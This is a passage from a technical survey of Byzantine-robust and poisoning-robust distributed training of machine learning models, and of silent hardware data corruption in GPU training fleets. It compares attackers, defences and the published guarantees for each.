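The step size $\alpha_t$ shrinks faster than $\beta_t$, so late in training the model hardly moves in the time an average needs to catch up. The averages for honest workers then approach the current gradient, even though individual reports are noisy and out of date. A Byzantine worker can send any number, but each report moves the parameter by only $\alpha_t$.

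Taking the sign of an average also removes signSGD's weakness under skewed noise. In the earlier example, 90% of individual votes have the wrong sign, but the running average approaches the mean, whose sign is correct.

If fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the model converges to the set of stationary points with probability one, so there is no error floor. After $T$ updates, a weighted average of the gradient's size, measured as the sum of absolute values, is at most of order

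$$d^{3/2}\,n\,T^{-1/4+\epsilon}$$

for any small $\epsilon>0$. The dependence on $T$ nearly matches synchronous training, but for a ResNet-18 the factor $d^{3/2}$ is about $4\times10^{10}$, and each update in this count uses one number from one worker. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict the length of a real run.

The theorem also assumes that honest workers share one loss and that every worker is equally likely to report next. If workers run at different speeds, the server has to correct for how often each one reports, or a fast attacker would again have too much influence.

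The method can tolerate one Byzantine worker even when each worker reports the slope along only one direction, rather than the full gradient. For a model with two parameters, four workers can use the directions $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-2,1)$, one each. Whenever the gradient is nonzero, the absolute slopes along any three of these directions add up to more than the absolute slope along the fourth.

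In a test on MNIST with similar data on all workers and 24% of them Byzantine, FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack, while the fastest method based on robust aggregation took 223 to 420 seconds. FAR-SIGN's final accuracy was 89.6% without an attack and 89.0% when attackers sent constant values. Logistic regression had reached 88.0% on MNIST in the 2018 tests of the median, so the task was easy and the main gain was speed.

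### Checks in open training runs

Public training runs over the internet must handle untrusted machines that join and leave. The Covenant-72B run relied on the two checks described in the first section: a validator that tests some updates, and scaling relative to the median norm.

Neither check is a κ-robust aggregation rule. Suppose all honest participants send the same vector $g$ and a fraction $\delta$ of participants send $-g$. A κ-robust rule must return $g$. But all the vectors have the same length, so scaling them to the median norm changes nothing, and their average is $(1-2\delta)g$.

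The validator can catch these reversed vectors, because applying $-g$ usually raises the loss. A small bias in the same direction every round is harder to detect, because an update that is mostly honest still lowers the loss on a small batch and the damage appears only after many rounds.

The Covenant-72B and Agora runs show that models with billions of parameters can be trained on machines belonging to many different owners. They don't show how well such training resists attack, because nobody knows how many participants in an open run were malicious. Measuring this would require planting known attackers who use the small-bias attacks from 2019 and later.

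### Training without a server

In gossip training, which has no central server, each machine must defend itself using only the few vectors its neighbours send. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare earlier minibatch methods in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, and all those with a convergence proof leave a lasting error. Their own approach starts by training with one of these robust methods. Each machine then computes gradients on two halves of a reserved dataset, exchanges them with its neighbours, scores the neighbours by what they send, and cuts its incoming links from suspicious ones. Ordinary training then continues on the remaining network. If the detection works, the error goes to zero at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{(n-b)T}$, as it would without an attack. The proof assumes that honest machines draw their data from one distribution and that a Byzantine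 machine's data come from another. Detection happens only once, so a machine that passes the check and starts attacking later keeps its links.

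## Bad workers compared with bad training examples, 2022–2026

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training examples but not the machines' software, so the attacker doesn't need to control any machine. Whether a method designed for Byzantine workers helps against this depends largely on which machines hold the corrupted examples.

### What each attacker controls

A Byzantine worker can send any vector, whereas a data poisoner can only change training examples. The machines holding those examples follow the protocol, so the server receives only correctly computed gradients. In a CIFAR-10 image, the poisoner has 3,072 numbers to change, while a Byzantine worker can set every entry of a gradient with millions of entries. Some gradients are also impossible whatever the data. The function $\max(x,y)$ has slope 0 or 1 in each variable, so no example can produce a slope of 50. But many losses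 do allow large gradients, such as squared error, whose gradient grows with the error.

A Byzantine worker can watch training and choose a new vector every round, while an attacker who poisons the data usually has to choose the examples before training starts. But bad examples stay in the dataset and can damage the next model trained on it, whereas replacing a bad machine ends its influence.

Theorists measure a Byzantine attacker's budget as a share of the workers and a poisoner's as a share of the examples. Guarantees about the average loss do not rule out targeted or backdoor poisoning, which changes the model's answers only on chosen inputs. *Witches' Brew* (2020) showed that such poisoning can succeed even against models trained on ImageNet, a large image collection.

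### The same 1% in two places

Suppose 100 workers hold equal amounts of data and 1% of all examples are bad. If one worker holds all the bad examples, it is Byzantine in the sense used so far. Ruan and colleagues list data poisoning among the causes of Byzantine behaviour. The guarantees then apply with $b=1$ and $n=100$, and the proved error floor for trimmed mean, with exact gradients and $B=0$, is $0.062\,G^2$.

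If the bad examples are spread evenly, a minibatch of 256 contains 2.56 of them on average and is clean with probability

$$0.99^{256}\approx0.076.$$

In a typical round, about 92 of the 100 workers therefore send a gradient that includes at least one bad example, and no aggregation rule can tolerate 92 Byzantine workers. A minibatch of fewer than 69 examples will more likely than not contain no bad ones. But worker momentum with $\beta=0.9$ averages gradients over roughly ten rounds, so with minibatches of 256, practically every running average includes bad examples.

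When bad examples are spread evenly across all the workers, each worker's error is small. Suppose 100 workers hold equal amounts of data, 1% of all the examples are bad, and each worker computes its gradient on all its data. A clean example has the loss $x^2/2$ and a bad one has the loss $(x-a)^2/2$. If the bad examples are all on one machine, 99 workers send $x$ and one sends $x-a$. Any κ-robust rule then returns $x$, and training converges to the right answer, 0. If the bad examples are spread evenly, all 100 workers send $x-0.01a$. A κ-robust rule must return that shared vector, so training converges to $0.01a$. Plain averaging converges to $0.01a$ in both cases.

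Robust aggregation therefore gives no protection against bad examples spread evenly across the workers, since the server has no clean worker for comparison. Shuffling the data makes the workers' gradients more alike, which lowers the error floor caused by Byzantine machines, but it also spreads each contributor's bad examples over all the machines. Keeping each contributor's data together lets the server isolate a bad contributor, but the gradients then differ more, which increases $G$.

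Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, analyse both placements at once. A fraction $\delta$ of the workers have entirely corrupt data, and on every other worker a fraction $p$ of the examples is corrupt. For smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the best achievable gap between the final loss and its minimum is of order

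$$\frac{\delta G^2+p\,\sigma_1^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient on a single example. To reach this order, workers also have to defend against their own data, by robustly combining the gradients of individual examples before they send anything.

The second term comes from applying the argument about two possible worlds within one dataset. Suppose 99% of the examples agree on one gradient and 1% on another. The odd 1% may be bad, or they may be rare but genuine while an equal number of the others are bad. If the odd gradients are ten standard deviations from the rest, no method can guarantee a squared gradient below about $\sigma_1^2/400$ in both cases. When minibatches of 256 have $\sigma=10$, $\sigma_1^2$ is 25,600 and the limit is about 64, far above the 0.028 reached without an attack. The limit would be much lower for data without such extreme genuine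 examples.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that when workers' data differ greatly, corrupting whole workers does more harm than spreading the same number of bad examples across workers. Ignoring constants, their formula puts the threshold at $G^2 > \sigma_1^2$, where $G$ measures how much workers' data differ. On a cluster with well-shuffled data, $G$ is close to zero and spreading the examples does more harm.

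### Turning gradient attacks into data

Every poisoning attack is also a gradient attack, as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) notes, because a Byzantine worker can compute gradients on the poisoned data and send them. Reproducing a gradient attack by poisoning data is harder, since there may be no dataset that produces the gradients the attacker wants.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove a converse for personalised federated learning. Each user $i$ has a dataset $D_i$ and a personal model $\theta_i$, and the server keeps a global model $\rho$. In the standard version, training minimises

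$$\sum_i \mathcal L_i(\theta_i,D_i)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert\rho-\theta_i\rVert^2,$$

where the second sum keeps the personal models close to the global one. One user wants to move the global model to a chosen target. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The users' losses are convex and the step size is constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed vector.
- A user who provides enough data labelled by some model will end up with approximately that model, whatever data the others provide. Linear and logistic regression have this property.

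A gradient attack can then bring the global model to the target if and only if some dataset can bring it arbitrarily close. The proof works because the global model depends on a user's data only through that user's personal model. For any fixed gradient the attacker might send, some personal model has the same effect on the global model. The attacker can lead training to this personal model by providing enough examples labelled with it.

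In a test on MNIST, 2,000 fabricated images were enough to make the global model classify every digit as the next one, even though ten honest users had provided a total of 60,000 images. The fabricated images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack using valid values needed considerably more images.

The theorem sets no limit on the size of the fabricated dataset, so it shows that the two attacks are equally powerful for a given number of compromised users, but not that they are equally powerful for a given number of bad examples. It also doesn't cover most neural network training, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function they compute, so data labelled by a network do not determine a unique set of parameters. The theory does essentially apply to training only the last layer while keeping the earlier layers fixed.

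For full neural networks, the evidence is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) gave the gradient attacker and the data poisoner the same information, including the current weights, and let both act at every step. The poisoner searched for images whose correctly computed gradients matched a malicious gradient as closely as possible. The experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

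| Training method | Gradient attack | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with plain averaging | about 10% accuracy when 1% of inputs are malicious | three of four runs diverged at 1% |
| SGD with MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10% | 15% accuracy at 5% | drastic loss of accuracy at 5% |
| Adam with plain averaging | about 10% accuracy at 1% | slower training, with a fall from 67% to about 62% at 20% |

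These are the results for the A Little Is Enough attack. Poisoned images that imitated reversed gradients did little harm at 1%. Bouaziz and colleagues think Adam, a widely used optimiser, prevented sudden divergence by rescaling each step. Poisoning was also less effective when the images had to resemble real ones.

The experiments show that data alone can ruin a neural network, but the poisoner was unusually powerful because it could tailor the data to the weights at every step. Somebody who uploads images once, before training, cannot do this. Bouaziz and colleagues report that earlier one-off poisoning attacks had only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks. Bareilles and colleagues nevertheless take the two results as a reason to study robust aggregation outside distributed training, since a single machine can also apply an aggregation rule to the gradients of individual examples.

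### The same order of training error

Byzantine workers are stronger adversaries than workers with corrupt data, so a defence against them could be less accurate than a defence against poisoning alone. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2024 that the worst-case loss gap is larger by at most a constant factor. When a fraction $\delta$ of the workers have entirely corrupt data, no method can guarantee a loss gap below order $\delta G^2/\mu$. Trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves that order even against Byzantine workers.

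The reason appears in the ten-worker example in the section on unlike data, where the two suspicious workers only sent true gradients of a fixed loss, as workers with corrupt data would.

The number of steps also matches. Both adversaries can force a method to take on the order of

$$\frac{1+b}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\epsilon}+\frac L\mu\log\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the error floor. The proved upper bound has an extra factor of $L/\mu$ in the first term, so it matches only for well-conditioned losses. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable for the whole class of losses they study.

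Bounds of the same order can still differ greatly in practice. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, the theorem guarantees a loss gap of at most $3.8\,G^2/\mu$ in a long run. The two-world example rules out guarantees below about $0.016\,G^2/\mu$, about 240 times lower. A defence built only for poisoning could have a guarantee anywhere between these two values.

### When plain averaging is the better defence

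The worst-case analysis also assumes that a poisoner's gradients can be arbitrarily far from the honest ones. This does not hold for label poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the labels. For a fixed image, a wrong label changes the gradient of logistic regression by a limited amount. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved such a limit for logistic regression with several classes and found in experiments that the distance between poisoned and honest gradients also stayed bounded for neural networks.

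Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's true gradient and the honest mean. If a fraction $\delta$ of the workers are poisoned, the plain average of exact gradients differs from the honest mean by at most $\delta A$, so the error floor is of order $\delta^2A^2$. A robust rule's error depends instead on how much honest workers differ, because the rule may discard honest gradients that look unusual.

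Suppose nine honest workers each hold images of a different digit. In one coordinate, the only worker with threes reports $-8$ and the other eight report $+1$, so the honest mean is 0. The tenth worker has wrong labels but no threes, and also reports $+1$. Trimmed mean discards the $-8$ and one $+1$ and returns $+1$, whereas the plain average of all ten values is $0.1$.

When the data differ this much, $A$ is of the same order as $\zeta$, the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. The table gives the resulting error floors for nonconvex losses as multiples of $\zeta^2$, omitting numerical constants. FABA is another rule that removes outliers.

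| Rule | Error floor | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A lower bound of order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\zeta^2)$ applies to every method that is not given the identities of the honest workers in advance, so plain averaging has the best possible order here.

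Peng and colleagues tested this with one poisoned worker in ten. That worker either replaced each label $y$ with $9-y$ or chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When each worker held a single class, every rule lost accuracy, but averaging did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. When the data was shuffled, most methods came close to attack-free accuracy on the neural networks, but averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules in logistic regression. The logistic regression result agrees with the 2018 test of wrong labels on MNIST, in which the median also beat averaging.

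Averaging is therefore sensible only if honest workers' data differ greatly and the attacker can alter nothing but labels. An attacker who can also choose the inputs is much more dangerous, as Bouaziz and colleagues showed by using poisoned images against plain averaging.

### A difference on new data

Most of the guarantees so far concern the loss on the honest workers' training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much worse the model may do on new data than on the training data, and found that Byzantine workers can cause a larger gap than poisoned data.

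Stability is how much the model's loss on any one input can change when one of an honest worker's training examples is replaced. An algorithm that reacts strongly to one example may have fitted chance features of its training set. The expected difference between the loss on new data and the loss on training data is at most the largest such change.

The analysis covers convex, smooth losses whose gradients have length at most $C$. The server uses a rule called SMEA, which looks for the $n-b$ vectors that vary least along their most variable direction and averages them. After $T$ steps of size $\gamma$, with $N$ examples per worker, replacing one example changes the loss by at most

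$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{b}{n-b}+\frac{1}{(n-b)N}\right)$$

under data poisoning, and this is the best possible order. With Byzantine workers, the first fraction becomes at least of order $\sqrt{b/(n-2b)}$ if a third or more of the workers are Byzantine. For 49 out of 100, the two expressions are 0.96 and 4.95.

A case with 15 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, shows how the larger change arises. Let the loss of a model with parameter $x$ on an example $z$ be $zx$, so that its gradient is $z$ at every $x$. Of the ten honest workers, five hold only examples equal to $C$ and five hold only examples equal to $-C$.

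1. The Byzantine workers all send $2C$. The ten values with the smallest variance are now the five $2C$s and the five $C$s, so the server moves the parameter by $1.5\gamma C$ in every step.
2. In a second run, one honest example is 0 instead of $C$. The Byzantine workers notice the slightly different gradient and send an enormous value instead. The server discards it and averages the ten honest gradients, which nearly cancel, so the parameter hardly moves.

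Changing one example has separated the two models by about $1.5\gamma CT$. Poisoned workers could not cause this separation, because no example has a gradient of $2C$ and a dataset chosen beforehand cannot depend on what honest workers send. Poisoning can still cause some instability, because a small change in one honest gradient may change which of two groups of workers the server selects, replacing up to $b$ of the $n-b$ vectors it averages.

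A bound on training error doesn't show this difference because it depends only on how far the aggregate is from the honest gradient at each step, not on where the bad vectors came from. A stability bound compares two whole training runs, and for that comparison it helps to know that the bad vectors are gradients of a fixed, smooth loss.

Boudou and colleagues also construct a data distribution on which the gap between new and training data is exactly proportional to the instability. On it, the gap under a Byzantine attack exceeds the gap under any poisoning attack by a factor of order

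$$\frac{n-b}{\sqrt{b(n-2b)}},$$

which is 2 when a third of the workers are Byzantine and about 5 for 49 out of 100. In a numerical test with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack was also worse with fewer than five attackers, but nobody has proved whether the difference there is more than a constant factor. The proved separation covers convex losses and one aggregation rule. It also requires fixed datasets. If honest workers draw fresh examples in every step, the 2024 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues gives comparable losses on new data for both adversaries.

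The result suggests a use for zero-knowledge proofs. With this cryptographic method, a worker can prove that it computed its gradient correctly on data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then attack only by poisoning its data. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because a gradient computed correctly on bad data would pass the check.

### How many attackers are realistic

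In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that most research on Byzantine workers assumes attacks that nobody could carry out. Attack papers commonly assume that a quarter of the participants are malicious, which is 250 million devices for a phone keyboard with a billion installations. Buying that many at about \$25 each would cost over \$6 billion. An attacker who took over existing phones instead would have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code up to date. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

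They consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients, or to control the updates of up to 0.01%. In their experiments with plain averaging, attacks of this size affected accuracy as follows.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Forged updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
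| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust on this evidence. That is fair for data poisoning but not for forged updates, which lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. They call even a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service.

Shejwalkar and colleagues make a stronger case for simple defences. With norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, or another robust rule, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning. In settings where the participants are a few dozen banks or hospitals, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging. Forged updates could be more harmful there, but Shejwalkar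 and colleagues think they are unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

The 2022 equivalence paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues disputes this, arguing that gradient attacks are realistic because fabricated data can have the same effect, and fabricating data requires only accounts. They cite Facebook's report that it removed around six billion fake accounts in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already keeps out fake accounts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether that assumption holds.

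The two sides agree more on the remedy. In their MNIST test, Farhadkhani and colleagues protected the global model against a gradient attack by replacing the squared distance in the training objective with the ordinary distance. This caps each user's pull on the global model, much as norm-bounding caps the length of an update.

The cost argument applies to services with millions of users. The Agora run had 330 nodes, so someone with four machines would control more than 1% of them, and someone with 33 would control 10%. A simple cap on update length also protects less well at such shares, because the error floor it leaves rises with the share of Byzantine workers.

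The 2024 result on training error supports worst-case methods when the operator cannot predict how data will be corrupted, since these methods also achieve the best possible order of error against poisoned workers. But the result only compares guarantees under attack. Chen, Zhang and Huang found that robust rules lose considerable accuracy when nobody attacks and workers' data differ greatly. A service that expects one compromised client in ten thousand would lose this accuracy in nearly every round, whereas capping the length of updates has little effect on accuracy when no update is unusually long.

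## Silent hardware errors in accelerator fleets, 2021–2026

Even when a company trains on its own cluster, with no anonymous participants, a defective chip can cause a worker to send wrong gradients. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error. The Byzantine model covers such errors in principle, but it omits some options available to the cluster's owner, such as repeating a suspicious computation on another machine.

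Early reports from large fleets concerned CPUs. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating in 2018, and its report *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes data-centre CPUs that sometimes compute incorrectly. These errors were repeatable and came from the characteristics of particular devices, unlike the random bit flips that radiation can cause in any chip. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, described similar "mercurial" cores at Google. Both companies found a few such cores per several thousand machines.

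*SiliFuzz* (2021) presents a way to find defective chips by running automatically generated tests on many CPU cores and comparing the results. A defect may be present from the first day or develop with wear, so a chip that passes a test may still become defective later.

### Why memory protection misses wrong arithmetic

Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), which store a few check bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit and detects two. But ECC only checks that data comes out of memory as it went in. If a faulty multiplier computes 2 × 3 as 7, the memory stores the 7 with matching check bits and later returns it unchanged. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two coding models, explains that the arithmetic circuits have no such protection.

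Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated defects in a data-centre GPU by holding single points in its circuits at 0 or 1. Across 63 small test programs, about 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a hang or an error that the hardware detected. Of some 600 million wrong output values, 51% were zeros and 48% were ordinary but incorrect numbers. Only 1% were infinite or NaN ("not a number", an undefined result), the values that software most easily detects.

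The share of zeros is partly due to the set-up. The output memory started at zero, so a fault that prevented a write left a zero. In a real training run, the memory could instead hold an old value that looks plausible.

Real hardware defects are hard to reproduce. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run gave a different loss. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's production cluster. Some failed only for inputs within certain ranges, and the share of replays that produced an error varied from 100% down to one in a hundred million.

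Only a quarter of the faults in that study were found before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. ECC counts, clock speeds and temperatures did not predict the faults.

A cluster that passes the standard hardware diagnostics can still contain defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues estimate that these tests catch 30% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues estimate about 70%. Both teams worked with ByteDance, so the gap probably reflects different samples of GPUs.

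### How often it happens in training

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites figures from two large training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

Llama's 16,384 GPUs had six silent errors in 54 days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance later ran an automatic detector called AEGIS on its own jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a 10,000-GPU job would have one about every eight days. The three sources roughly agree, but they count only detected errors, so the true rates may be higher.

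Silent corruption caused only about 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama run, but tracing it to a chip can take a long time. Zheng and colleagues describe a job that engineers ran ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed free of spikes in the third and fourth, and spiked again in the fifth and sixth at different steps. Because a software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, this irregular pattern led the engineers to a defective GPU.

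### How one bad gradient reaches every replica

In data-parallel training, each worker holds a replica of the model and updates it with the average of all workers' gradients. With 100 replicas, an error of 0.01 in one gradient becomes 0.0001 in the average and does little harm, while an error of a million becomes 10,000 and overwhelms the correct gradients. All replicas make the same bad update, so their weights still match and comparing them does not reveal the error.

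Clipping the averaged gradient keeps the step small but does not restore its direction. If one replica's error has made the average 10,000 times too long, clipping it back to normal length also shrinks the honest replicas' contribution by a factor of 10,000, and the step still points almost entirely along the error.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that if the gradient's norm becomes infinite, clipping multiplies the whole gradient by zero. The step then discards the gradients from every replica, possibly computed on thousands of GPUs, and the optimiser moves on momentum alone. Clipping each replica's gradient before averaging would preserve the contributions of the unaffected replicas.

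During one Poolside training run, a single machine silently corrupted arithmetic so badly that the global gradient norm peaked at about $10^6$. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the activations, the values that pass between layers, were smaller. After engineers isolated the machine, training continued following a short correction period.

### Fifteen defective machines

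The most detailed evidence from real faults comes from Ma and colleagues, who obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They trained the same model simultaneously on each defective machine and on a healthy one. The compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the defect.

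Errors accumulate during training, so it is hard to tell how much error a chip introduces at any one moment. In the experiments, correct values were therefore copied from the healthy node to the defective one at different intervals.

| Level of comparison | When correct values replaced faulty ones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a layer | after every attention or feed-forward computation | errors on 12 of 15 nodes |
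| One optimiser step | after every update of the weights | gradient error of at most 5.1% of the gradient norm |
| A training period | never | nearly identical loss, but different weights |

At the first level, about 3% of the values in the worst node's attention outputs were wrong, while another node had fewer than one error per hundred trillion values. The errors came in bursts. Some wrong values were hundreds of times too large, and a few in one node's backward pass were off by a factor of trillions.

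These figures may understate how often the nodes fail in normal use. Copying values after every computation left the chips partly idle, and some defects appear only under heavy load. One node rarely made errors in this test but produced a wrong gradient at every step of the second test, which interrupted computation less.

At the second level, the gradients were much closer to correct. The largest error on any node was 5.1% of the gradient norm, and the median of the nodes' worst errors was about 0.8%.

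Near a stationary point, a single minibatch gradient has a typical length of $\sigma$. If one of 100 replicas always has an error of 5.1% in the most harmful direction, the average is therefore off by $0.051\sigma/100$. For $\sigma=10$, the squared error is 0.000026, about a thousandth of the 0.028 that 100 honest workers could guarantee in the earlier example. Plain averaging is safe against faults of this size. A median or trimmed mean would rarely single them out, because honest minibatch gradients differ from one another by much more than the size of the fault.

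The third experiment let the errors accumulate. Every defective node had nearly the same training loss as the healthy node, but its weights drifted away from the healthy node's. One node made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hardware error only triggers the drift, and that the shape of the loss surface amplifies small differences.

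A second set of tests showed that a model with different weights is not necessarily less accurate. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most defective nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order.

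Some runs on the reading-comprehension dataset CosmosQA had loss spikes. Most recovered, but on one node the spike came near the end of training and accuracy fell to zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy node. The same node gave normal results on two other tasks, scoring 84.7% on one of them against the healthy node's 83.8%. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe for another.

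These tests trained each model entirely on one defective node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a large run where most replicas are healthy. But the pre-training runs were short and the models small by current standards. A later study on real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was, and that NaNs occurred when training larger models.

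### What injected faults add

Real defects appear at unpredictable times, so researchers also insert errors deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, had a measurable effect on the loss. Flips did much more damage in the backward pass than in the forward pass, because there they changed the gradient directly.

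In the main test, the researchers injected a fault about once every 100 steps, lasting between one and five steps. After 10,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50. Each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. A detector that repeated a step whenever the size of the weight updates jumped brought the loss back to 3.50 and slowed training by about 1%.

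This test favours the remedy in two ways. The researchers switched off the injected fault while rerunning the step, and they chose exponent bits that do visible damage. In the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues, exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Real faults should therefore cause fewer large jumps and more small errors, which this detector would miss.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the outputs of different parts of two language models in 1% of training steps. Each model had about 130 million parameters. Faults in the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

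The query and key faults are hard to detect because softmax turns the attention scores into weights between 0 and 1, so even a very wrong score produces a limited weight. But the model now attends to the wrong tokens, and the resulting gradient changes its parameters accordingly. Monitoring the loss or the size of the activations can easily miss this.

TrainSDC therefore uses three protections:

1. Each GPU computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
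2. In a few layers, each worker measures how much the layer changes the size of its activations. The system compares this number with the median of the other workers' numbers and repeats the step if one worker stands out.
3. The system multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. The update stays the same, but a flipped exponent bit is now more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

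In tests on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, the method kept the final loss within 0.001 of fault-free training, even under faults that made unprotected training diverge. It slowed training by 1.65% on the Llama model and 6.76% on the Qwen model. The median check alone caught 15–35% of small faults and 67–85% of large ones, so the overall result depends on combining it with the rest of the method.

Xia and colleagues assume a transient fault, which does not recur when the GPU repeats the computation. All 18 incidents AEGIS found came from permanent defects. These usually produce errors only intermittently, so repeating the work on the same GPU will often expose them. However, a GPU that fails every time may produce the same wrong result twice. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent faults, including those that show up intermittently.

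### How well the Byzantine model fits

A defective GPU can return zeros, slightly wrong numbers or enormous ones, so it is reasonable to assume that a bad worker can send any vector. Defects are rare and stay with the same device, which suits methods that use each worker's history, such as worker momentum. However, long periods without errors make that history less informative.

Other parts of the Byzantine model are far too pessimistic for hardware errors, which are not designed to hide among honest gradients and are not coordinated when the defects are independent. A permanent defect might by chance produce a constant bias like the one used in the 2019 attacks, but the measured gradient errors were small and came from a few machines at most.

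The Byzantine fault model underestimates how far a hardware error can spread. A large neural network does not fit on one GPU, so a group of GPUs shares each replica and exchanges intermediate results at every layer. One defective chip can corrupt the whole group's gradient. The relevant number of workers is therefore the number of replicas, which can be small.

A training run on 16,384 GPUs has 128 workers if each worker is a replica that needs 128 GPUs, and one defective chip then corrupts 0.8% of them. If each replica needs 4,096 GPUs, there are only four workers, and the same chip corrupts a quarter of them. Krum needs at least five workers to tolerate one that is Byzantine, so it could not be used in the second case.

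Errors can also arise during aggregation. The theory assumes a reliable server, but in a typical all-reduce each worker sums one slice of the gradient. If a defective GPU sums its slice incorrectly, every replica receives the wrong result, even if the original gradients were correct. The optimiser step is vulnerable too. In Poolside's version of Muon, one GPU in each group gathers the full gradient of a weight matrix, orthogonalises it and sends the pieces back to the others. A robust rule applied earlier cannot correct an error in this step.

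The biggest difference is that an operator who owns both the data and the machines can repeat a worker's computation elsewhere. In the ten-worker example of unlike data, the server could not tell whether the two odd workers were Byzantine. This operator can rerun their computation, and if the results match bit for bit, the gradients are genuine. The lower bounds for unlike data do not apply in this case, although a match does not show whether the data are good.

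Bit-for-bit comparison requires deterministic training. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Zheng and colleagues fixed the order of all computation and communication, and the time per step changed by less than 0.01%. Determinism would be much harder to achieve in an open run on many types of consumer GPU.

### What each defence costs

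Two robust aggregation rules, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, need little extra arithmetic. They need not increase traffic if every worker sends each slice of its gradient to the machine responsible for that slice, which computes the median or trimmed mean and returns it. But a defective machine could still corrupt the slice it aggregates.

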